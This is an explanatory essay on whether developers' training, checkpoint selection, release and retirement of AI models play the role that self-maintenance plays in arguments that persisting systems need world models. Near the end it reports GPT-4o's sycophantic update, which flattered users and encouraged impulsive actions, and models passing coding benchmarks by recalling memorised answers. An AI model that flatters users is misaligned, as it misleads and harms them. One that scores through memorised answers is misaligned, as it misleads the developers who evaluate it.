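# Developer selection, retraining and retirement as a substitute for self-maintenance in AI systems

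## What is the argument from self-maintenance to world models, and why do AI systems need a substitute premise?

Developers of AI systems shape which systems exist and which run. They adjust a system until it does well on some measure, pick one saved version out of many, decide whether to release it to the public, and later withdraw it in favour of a newer one. The term *developer selection* covers all of these activities. An organism such as a cow, by contrast, has to feed, repair and protect itself almost continuously, and if this *self-maintenance* stops, it soon ceases to exist.

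Several theorists, beginning with the mid-twentieth-century cyberneticians, who studied control and feedback in animals and machines, have argued that anything that keeps itself intact in a changing environment must in some sense model that environment. This *persistence argument* does not apply to current AI systems, because people keep them running. Developer selection might affect AI systems as the need to stay intact affects organisms, and it might favour systems with a *world model*, which is internal structure that tracks the state of the environment and how it changes, and that serves for tasks other than the one on which the system learned it. Or it might favour only the behaviour that developers happen to measure.

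### The persistence argument, with a cow

Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. To go on existing, a system must hold certain variables within bounds. A cow dies if its blood gets much too cold or much too hot.
2. Disturbances from outside push those variables towards the bounds. A cold wind draws heat out of the animal.
3. To counter disturbances, the system must respond differently to different ones, so it needs information about them. Burning extra fuel helps in a cold wind and harms in the August sun.
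4. A system whose responses depend in the right way on the state of its surroundings carries a model of those surroundings.

So a system that keeps itself intact in a changing environment carries a model of that environment.

The cow example comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the paper most often cited for the fourth premise. It describes two ways in which the animal keeps its temperature steady. A centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but only after it detects a drop in blood temperature. Nerves in the skin detect the cold itself, so the animal can respond before its blood cools. If someone places a sensitive temperature recorder in the cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the recorded temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby point out that responding to the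 cause can, in principle, remove all variation, which correcting errors after they occur can never do.

Premises 1 and 2 are almost trivially true of animals. Premise 3 has exceptions, since a thick hide slows heat loss in any wind without detecting anything. Even where the premise holds, the information may be slight, such as a reading of the blood or of the air at the skin. Premise 4 is needed to get from such information to a model.

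### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system under regulation, and it varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's response, which the regulator picks, perhaps with some randomness, according to S. The two together fix an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out. A regulator is optimal if no other way of choosing R given S yields a lower H(Z). The theorem is then that the *simplest* optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

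Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as probable overall as the other. Shifting some probability towards the response that produces it would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. Every response an optimal regulator might give in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby treat any remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by fixing one response for each state, which makes the regulator's response a function of the state.

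Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives a numerical example of this. Three states are equally likely, and in one of them the regulator tosses a coin between a response that gives the usual outcome and one that gives a different outcome. The usual outcome then occurs with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that gives the usual outcome, the entropy drops to zero.

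That result about entropy is sound, but it is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that "every" is too strong, since some optimal regulators are not models and are just needlessly complex. "Good" means only "predictable". Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that almost always drives a room to 350°F. A mechanism that held a cow's blood steadily at a lethal temperature would also count as good.

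The most serious problem is the meaning of "model". A function can be constant, so a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem, and Harwood does not think it sensible to say that such a regulator models anything. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of S. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator could then copy its input to its output and still count as a model of a very complicated system.

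Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain must model its environment, and the slogan has remained in use since. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI, though its argument is loose.

### Two repairs

Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator must contain something that deserves to be called a model. He assumes that the regulator receives information in two batches. It must reduce the first to a stored summary before it receives the second, and it acts only after receiving both. He also assumes that it decides optimally and that the summary holds as little information as it can. Finally, for any two different beliefs about the system that the first batch could justify, there must be some second batch for which the best action differs between the two beliefs. Under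 these conditions, the summary is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given the first batch, because it must keep every distinction that could affect a later decision and has no room for any others.

A cow that only had to decide how much fuel to burn could manage by storing one number. If it may also have to find shade, water or a gap in the fence, and cannot tell in advance which, it has to store more information about the field. Wentworth's conditions concern how varied the later tasks are and how many resources memory uses, not whether the system survives.

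Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead weaken the notion of a model so that the theorem covers every regulator. They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled machines and define a "good set" of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the coupled system never leaves once it is there. For any internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that can accompany it within that collection and interpret the list as what the agent "believes". Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists change over time consistently with the beliefs of someone who reasons correctly from the same actions and sensor readings but may forget some of what they learn.

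The result covers systems that regulate themselves as well as systems that regulate a room. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists, which would be close to the simplest form of the persistence argument. But the result also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. They call such a model trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects clue by clue also qualifies, with a model that is not trivial. Knowing only that an organism regulates itself does not tell us whether its model is closer to the doorstop's or the detective's, and the belief attributed to it depends as much on the observer's interpretation as on the organism.

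This ambiguity also arises in biology. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as collecting information and keeping an internal model, but the models they write down for it are simple dynamical systems.

### The free energy version

The most ambitious form of the persistence argument is the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) extends it to any "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from its surroundings. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out the steps. The argument concerns a system that holds a steady pattern of states by drawing in energy, as organisms and convection cells in a heated fluid do. It assumes that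 the system has a boundary, or "Markov blanket", such that inside and outside are statistically independent given the state of the boundary. For each boundary state, the most likely internal state can then be paired with a probability distribution over external states. Under this interpretation and some further approximations, the internal states move so as to reduce variational free energy. This is an upper bound on surprisal, −log p(s), which is large when the system meets sensory states s that are improbable for a system of its kind. Reducing variational free energy amounts to approximate Bayesian inference about the outside. The theory assumes persistence and derives what must be true of anything that persists, so it does not explain how a system comes to persist. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) also disputes the mathematics,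 giving counterexamples to the original central lemma and concluding that the interpretation as inference lacks sufficient justification. Even if that interpretation is accepted, the argument shows only that the system *can be interpreted* as modelling its surroundings, and Virgo and colleagues obtain much the same result with simpler mathematics.

### Where a language model drops out

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Language models of the same design differ in their *weights*, a long list of numbers stored in files on disk. These files stay the same whether the model predicts well or badly. Engineers copy the files, replace failed drives and cool the servers, and their company pays for the electricity.

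So premise 1 fails, because a language model does not itself have to keep any variable within bounds to continue existing. Some variables in its surroundings, such as chip temperature, must stay within bounds, but the cooling plant and its operators regulate those. By premises 3 and 4, the cooling plant would then need a model of the heat. Language models may well have world models, but the persistence argument gives no reason to expect that they do.

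In the persistence argument, premise 1 (self-maintenance) explains why a system regulates anything at all. Animals that regulated their blood badly died. The theorems about regulators do not need this premise. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature because someone designed it to and someone else bought it, and its existence does not depend on that temperature. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, makes a related point when it treats Conant and Ashby's theorem as a result about control that leaves open what physical organisation a model must belong to. If the persistence argument needs only a demand for regulation and a penalty for failure, another source might supply both.

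Enactivists would object to replacing self-maintenance with a penalty from outside, because they hold that meaning arises from an organism's need to maintain itself as a metabolic system. But their objection is more about whether the model's states mean anything to the model than about whether those states track the world.

### How developers make, choose and withdraw models

The obvious candidate for another source is what developers do, and it takes a little vocabulary to describe. A new language model starts with random weights. Developers show it text and compute a *training loss*, a number for how badly it predicts. The usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (the same form as surprisal in the free energy principle). If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss for it is about 0.69 in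 natural logarithms; at one in a hundred, it is about 4.6. The training program then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss, and makes it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

This is *gradient descent*, and training consists of a great many such steps on successive batches of text.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower body of material, for example to make the model follow instructions. Much of it uses a *reward*, a number that scores a whole response rather than a single token. The reward may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training makes responses with a high reward more probable.

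During training, developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, compare them, and continue with the ones they prefer. *Release* means putting a model into use outside the company, through an app, an interface for other programmers, or published weights. *Retirement* means taking it out of service, though developers may keep its weights for years. They also use the term *deprecation*, often for the notice they give before retirement. At each of these points, developers act on some measured quantity, which could be the loss, the reward, a benchmark result, user ratings, usage or cost. *Score* here means any of these quantities.

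### The substitution claim

One can rewrite the failed premise in terms of developer selection. A model must score well to get through training, be the checkpoint that developers keep, reach users and stay in service. Developers score it on varied situations, and to score well across them it must respond differently to different situations. It therefore needs information about them, and premise 4 follows as before. Anyone who accepts this rewriting accepts the *substitution claim*, that developer selection does for AI systems what the need to stay intact does for organisms.

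The claim treats two questions as one, though their answers could differ. The first is whether developer selection is the same *kind* of pressure as the need to stay intact, and the second is whether it has the same *effect* on what is inside the system. The kinds of pressure seem to differ, since a cow that fails to keep its blood warm dies, while a checkpoint with a poor benchmark result may sit on a disk indefinitely. Developer selection might still produce world models if the tasks were varied enough and memory scarce enough to meet Wentworth's conditions. Even a pressure very like the threat of death might produce only a fixed habit, comparable to a thick hide, that happens to suit every situation on which developers score the model.

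Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) is useful for the question of effect. He uses the term "selection theorem" for any result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. An agent's kind is, roughly, its main components, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that carries them out. This includes whether the agent has a world model, and in what form. He lists Conant and Ashby's theorem as an example, along with his own repair of it.

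Wentworth lists natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability as possible sources of selection pressure. A review posted beneath the essay makes explicit the assumption that only the measure of performance matters, not the details of the selection process. If that is right, whether a cow dies or a checkpoint is shelved makes little difference to what selection produces.

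It may not be right. Wentworth allows a selection theorem to describe the best possible systems without explaining how a process would find them. Conant and Ashby's theorem is of this sort. It applies to the simplest of the optimal regulators, and gradient descent on a finite body of text doesn't guarantee either optimality or simplicity. Newer theorems about agents that are competent at many tasks relax the optimality requirement. But applying a selection theorem to a real model still requires arguing that training gets close enough to what the theorem assumes, and that the score covers tasks as varied as the theorem requires.

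## Is minimising a loss a form of selection?

Wentworth lists machine-learning training alongside natural selection as a source of selection pressure, but a step of gradient descent does not much resemble a generation of animals reproducing. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection, which Arthur (2026) quotes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. If thin-coated cows leave fewer calves in a cold district, and calves take after their parents, the next generation will have thicker coats on average.

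In training there is usually one network, and each step of gradient descent adjusts all its weights slightly to reduce the loss. Nearly everything about the old network carries over into the new one. The new weights overwrite the old ones, which are lost unless developers have saved a checkpoint. The training program never builds the other networks that a step could have produced, so no competing networks are eliminated. The random starting weights and the choice of text for each batch introduce chance, but neither creates a population of networks to select from.

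The two processes also use different information. The gradient gives a direction of change for every weight at once, whereas a cow's death in a hard winter doesn't show which of her genes should have been different, or in what direction.

So gradient descent on a single network fails Lewontin's first condition. But this difference in mechanism might not affect the result.

### Selection without a population

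Arthur argues that selection doesn't require populations or reproduction. His broader category, *cumulative selection*, covers any system whose features vary at random, whose states last for different lengths of time, and which changes gradually enough that each state lasts about as long as recent ones did. He illustrates it with an example from Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who guesses a whole new combination every second should expect to need about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter and only the others spin, the lock should open in about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing reproduces.

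Arthur counts neural networks among his examples. Gradient descent fits the category awkwardly, though, because he requires random variation and the gradient aims every change. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show how much the aiming matters. They consider a single network that changes by blind mutation:

1. Add a random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every weight.
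2. Compute ΔU, the resulting change in the loss U.
3. Keep the mutation with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), and otherwise restore the old weights.

Mutations that lower the loss are always kept. Mutations that raise it are kept less often the more they raise it, and β sets how strict this rule is.

To see where this leads, take a small mutation ε that raises the loss, together with its mirror image −ε, which is equally likely and lowers the loss by about the same amount. The network always keeps −ε. It keeps ε with probability of about 1 − β(ε·∇U), where ∇U is the gradient. The average movement from the pair is

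½[(1 − β(ε·∇U))ε − ε] = −½β(ε·∇U)ε.

Averaged over all possible mutations, this comes to −(βσ²/2)∇U, a step of gradient descent with step size βσ²/2. Any single run wanders randomly around the average path. If mutations are accepted only when the loss does not rise, the average path still runs downhill, but the length of the average step no longer depends on the slope's steepness. In simulations with shallow and deep networks, Whitelam and colleagues also saw the correspondence for mutations of finite size.

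The lack of rivals alone therefore doesn't make gradient descent lead somewhere different from blind variation followed by selective retention. It does affect how much computation is needed. In a network with a million weights, a typical proposed mutation has length 1,000σ, but under the strict rule the formula gives average downhill progress of only about 0.4σ per proposal.

The correspondence holds for small mutations, but Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes in which many networks exchange information, or in which mutations alter a network's structure, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two parents, seems closer to those schemes than to a single network with slightly altered weights.

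The result also holds for any loss function. The acceptance rule treats two networks with the same loss alike, whatever goes on inside them. Someone who already believes that selection favours world models could use the correspondence to extend that belief to gradient descent, but the correspondence gives no reason to hold it.

### The Price equation

A more general comparison starts from an equation by the population geneticist George Price. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to bring natural selection and most learning algorithms under one formula. If θ is a trait, w is relative fitness and a bar marks the average, the Price equation is

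Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

The covariance term is the change that comes from some variants leaving more descendants than others. The other term is the change in the variants themselves between parent and offspring.

Suppose half of a herd have coats 2 cm thick and relative fitness 0.8, the other half have coats 4 cm thick and relative fitness 1.2, and calves exactly resemble their parents. The average thickness rises from 3 cm to 3.2 cm, and the covariance term accounts for the whole increase. This 0.2 cm equals the variance of coat thickness (1 cm²) times the slope of fitness against thickness (0.2 per cm).

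Frank generalises that product to

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where f is usually the slope of performance, M (the "metric") sets how far a given slope moves each trait, b covers systematic extras such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In the herd, M is the variance of the coats. In plain gradient descent it is the step size. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, builds its M from the gradients it has met along the way, which Frank describes as substituting a history for a population.

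The source of M makes a practical difference. A herd whose coats are all alike cannot respond to a run of cold winters, because the variance is zero. A single network can respond to any nonzero slope, because engineers supply the step size. Gradient descent also avoids the delay that occurs when natural selection has used up the existing variation and more has to arise.

Applied literally to a population of one network, the Price equation has zero covariance, so all the change falls under its other term, which in biology covers whatever happens to a lineage besides selection. Frank responds that the update depends only on quantities such as M and f, so the same formula applies whether they come from a population or from the geometry around a single point. He is right about how to calculate the update, but this doesn't show that change in a population and change in a single network have the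 same cause.

Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change", and says that in its purely descriptive form the Price equation is a tautology, since it defines fitness by comparing frequencies before and after. His formula also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, a standard technique in numerical optimisation, so it cannot distinguish selection from other ways of improving.

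### How a rare behaviour spreads

Evolutionary theorists also use the *replicator equation*, which predicts how fast each type's share of a population grows. The rate equals the type's share times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. One can compare this directly with training on a reward.

Take a language model that faces a question it cannot answer. With probability p it admits this (behaviour A), and otherwise it guesses (behaviour B). Raters give A a reward that is higher by d. The average reward lies below A's by (1−p)d, so replicator dynamics would give

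dp/dt = p(1−p)d.

Now suppose instead that the model has an adjustable number for each behaviour, y_A and y_B, and turns them into probabilities with the usual *softmax* rule, p = e^(y_A)/(e^(y_A) + e^(y_B)). Plain *policy gradient* changes these numbers in the direction that most increases the expected reward. The slope of the expected reward is p(1−p)d with respect to y_A and −p(1−p)d with respect to y_B, so the gap between them widens at the rate 2p(1−p)d. A change in the gap then changes p by p(1−p) times as much. The result is

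dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)²d.

| Probability of A | Replicator dynamics | Plain policy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25d | 0.125d | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09d | 0.016d | about 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099d | 0.0002d | about 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.001d | 0.000002d | about 500 |

When the model admits ignorance one time in a hundred (p = 0.01), plain policy gradient is about 50 times slower than replicator dynamics. Raising that rate to one in two takes 4.6/d units of time under replicator dynamics and about 54/d under plain policy gradient. A larger step size does not remove the difference in speed. Doubling it would make the two match at p = 0.5, but plain policy gradient would still be about 25 times slower at p = 0.01.

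Rarity slows the replicator once, because few individuals are there to multiply, but it slows plain policy gradient twice. A rare behaviour contributes little to the expected reward, and the softmax then shrinks the effect of any change in its inputs. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect in a coin game that a player wins by matching the opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails after that, and the player also has a third option that always loses. Plain policy gradient learned to play heads and then recovered so slowly after the switch that its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, an algorithm closely related to replicator dynamics, the shortfall stayed constant.

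*Natural* policy gradient restores the replicator form. It measures step size by how much the probabilities change, whereas plain policy gradient measures it by how much the underlying numbers change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that with this correction each number grows at the rate of its own reward, so the gap between y_A and y_B widens at the rate d, and dp/dt is again p(1−p)d. The paper describes plain policy gradient as a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

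Updates that are closer to replicator dynamics are noisier when a program has to learn from sampled behaviour. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the replicator-style algorithm of Hennes and colleagues has to scale up the update for each sampled action to make up for the action's rarity. If an action has a probability of 0.01, its update is multiplied by 100. In plain policy gradient this correction cancels out, so the updates are less noisy.

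The choice of algorithm also affects how training treats behaviours that earn the same reward. If two behaviours are equally good and both better than average, replicator dynamics leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Under plain policy gradient, the logit that sets each behaviour's probability grows in proportion to that probability, so the ratio shifts towards the more common behaviour. Suppose a model could earn the same reward either by consulting a world model or by following a habit. If training adjusted these two routes in the same way, plain policy gradient would favour whichever one the model already used more.

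A real language model is much more complicated than this. It has no separate number for each behaviour, so a change in weights that makes it more likely to admit ignorance about chemistry will probably also affect what it says about history. But even in the simplest possible case, whether training on a reward resembles natural selection depends on which algorithm the developers use.

### Development or selection

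Some researchers accept that evolution is a good comparison for AI, but not for the training of a single model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) likens gradient descent on a model's loss to the biological development of a single organism. It likens evolution to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which determine which models people use, copy or ban. The paper isn't consistent about this, since it soon afterwards calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in the construction of today's most powerful systems.

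Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, separates training from selection more sharply. He calls what happens within a training run "developmental optimisation" and says that the Price equation is not an analysis of it. He treats whole trained models with frozen weights as the organisms. They evolve only if successors inherit enough from their predecessors and success affects which models developers build on. He does not claim that the commercial market meets these conditions.

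If training is analogous to an organism's development, then minimising a loss is not the counterpart of natural selection, even though it does the most to shape the model. Choosing checkpoints, deciding on release and retiring models are better counterparts, but they act on few candidates. Picking one checkpoint out of eight provides at most three bits of information, far too little to specify a world model. It could still favour a model that has a world model over one that doesn't, provided that training had produced both. The analogy with development is also imperfect, because an embryo must stay alive the whole time it develops, whereas a half-trained network can predict badly for thousands of steps and still continue training.

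Other researchers look for selection inside the network. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues that random starting weights provide a large stock of "weight patterns", combinations of connected weights that may or may not be useful, and that gradient descent strengthens those that reduce error and weakens the rest. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes the same view and compares it with older neuroscience theories of competition between groups of neurons. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies a similar idea to cognitive patterns such as motivations. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) treats groups of weights as populations that grow or shrink under replicator-like equations, but the equations are part of its method, so this is not evidence that ordinary training follows them.

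Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Such networks solve the task by arranging the numbers in circles. Many different circles would work, and they differ in how many places apart they put consecutive numbers. The random initial weights contain faint traces of all the possible circles, but by the end of training all but three to five have shrunk almost to nothing.

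A circle's initial strength predicted how often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one circle much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time. Networks with more room to represent each number kept more circles, much as a richer habitat supports more species. The network also needed several circles together to do the task well. With only one, it could not do the task; with two, its loss was still considerable; and with three, its loss was close to zero.

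This is selection in something like Arthur's sense, though not in Lewontin's, since circles grow and shrink without producing offspring. "Fittest" is a slightly misleading word for the winners. The circles are mathematically equivalent, so those that started strong mostly had a head start and were no better suited to the task. Plain policy gradient similarly favours the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours. Biologists would probably compare this head start to a founder effect, in which the chance make-up of an island's first few settlers shapes the later population.

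Systems that perform about equally well can differ internally because of chance or the method used to produce them. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) compares evolutionary training with gradient descent on simulated networks of molecules that classify chemical mixtures. The two methods performed about equally well overall, but no two runs produced identical networks. Five of the strongest links recurred in most of the solutions found by gradient descent. Even a close mathematical correspondence between training and evolution would therefore not settle whether both produce world models.

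The two readings are compatible because the first concerns the whole network, which develops during training, and the second concerns patterns within it, which compete. On the second reading, minimising a loss counts as selection among these patterns, and it acts at every step. This makes the substitution claim more plausible than it is if only finished models are selected. But because selection then acts on parts, training would build up a world model only if the model's parts lowered the loss, separately or in combination as the circles do, and if no simpler habit lowered it first. It also matters for the persistence argument that a cow stays alive partly by responding to the cold, whereas a circle in the weights does nothing to keep itself going. The circle lasts only because the training program keeps strengthening whatever lowers the loss.

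## What do developers score when they choose a checkpoint and decide on release?

Training usually leaves a developer with several finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes these variants as differing in their fine-tuning or training settings, performing about equally well overall and excelling at different tasks. Choosing one means accepting worse results on some tasks for better results on others, and a clear lead on one prominent measure can determine which one the developer picks. This is closer to Lewontin's picture than gradient descent is, because the developer keeps only some members of a varied population.

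### How OpenAI reviews a candidate

After an update to GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI described its update procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o, then a model in the company's ChatGPT app, had received five major updates in about a year. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

OpenAI first ran a candidate model through automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it, which they called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress over time. It also checked whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, it ran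 an *A/B test*, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

OpenAI writes that "we" decided whether to launch, but doesn't name a person or committee. Users influence the decision through their ratings, although they don't make it.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has 27 candidates whose true quality varies around a common average, and tests each of them once. Each result is then

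score = quality + noise,

where noise is whatever would come out differently if the developer repeated the test, such as which users happened to vote. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 lies on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean. The winner usually owes this lead partly to quality and partly to luck. If half the variance in scores is noise, then on average only half of the lead is real.

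For example, suppose the scores have a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of 20. The top score will be about 1,240, but the winner's true quality will be about 1,220, and a second test of the same model would probably give a score near that. The true qualities have a standard deviation of about 14, so with a perfect test the developer would have picked a candidate of about 1,228. The noise therefore makes the winner look about 20 points better than it is, and leaves the developer with a model about 8 points worse than the best candidate.

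Animal breeders make the same calculation with the *breeder's equation*,

R = h²S.

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because she had the best pasture, and her calves inherit only the genes. In the earlier example, where the herd's average coat thickened from 3 cm to 3.2 cm, calves exactly resembled their parents, so h² was 1. With an h² of one half, the average would have risen to only 3.1 cm.

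h² has a slightly different meaning for checkpoints, where it measures how much of the variation in scores would recur if the developer repeated the test. The weights are copied exactly, so users receive a model of the same quality as the one the developer tested.

| Candidates | Expected lead of the top score (standard deviations) | Real part if half the variance is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
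| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Testing more candidates gives a better winner, but with sharply diminishing returns. A developer could instead test the same candidates more often. In the example above, testing 27 candidates four times each takes as many tests as testing 108 candidates once each, and both give a real gain of about 25 points. But the winner of the 108 would appear to lead by about 51 points, compared with about 32 for the winner of the 27. A developer who tests many candidates once can therefore make as much progress as one who tests fewer candidates repeatedly, but overestimate that progress by much more.

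All this concerns random noise, which averages out over repeated tests. If a score reliably measures the wrong thing, h² can still be close to 1, and repeating the test will not reveal the mistake.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The method assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate of a model's skill. Publishing only the best of several results breaks this assumption.

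Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test variants privately and choose which result to publish. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Singh and colleagues could not see these variants' scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

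They estimated the possible gain with their own experiment. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The whole 17-point gap is noise. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its true rating. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

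The simulations are less useful because two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Singh and colleagues report that the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points higher than a single submission, but elsewhere they give a gain of about 100 points for only 10 variants.

A company can also raise its rating by training on the questions that Arena visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, their model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The gain is repeatable, so it would count as quality in the breeder's equation, but much of it comes from adapting the model to Arena visitors.

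Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. This is a reason to be cautious about their criticism of the site's policies, but it hardly affects the result with the identical copies.

### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

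Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Two days after completing the rollout, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

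A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. Users may well have approved of the update again, but they were approving of the wrong trait. Similarly, a breeder who selects only for milk yield can end up with less fertile cows if the two traits are linked. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning. OpenAI overruled its expert testers, whose impressions were more independent of the training.

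OpenAI afterwards promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks to measure capability. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a problem description and the existing code, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests.

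OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 problems (59.4%), which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct program that uses any other name fails.

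An impossible problem affects the ranking only if some candidates pass it, which they may do because they have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case the model's written reasoning included a detail that was in the software's later release notes but not in the problem description. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce problem descriptions or official solutions from memory.

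The best reported score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That is a gain of 30 problems, about as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. This does not show that memory explains the whole rise, but a developer who chose between two candidates on a difference of a few points might have picked the one that remembered more answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. By the lower count, fewer than 73% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about 8% of the benchmark.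 By the engineers' count, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14%. Some of these passes may have been incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, and others may have met requirements that the task never stated.

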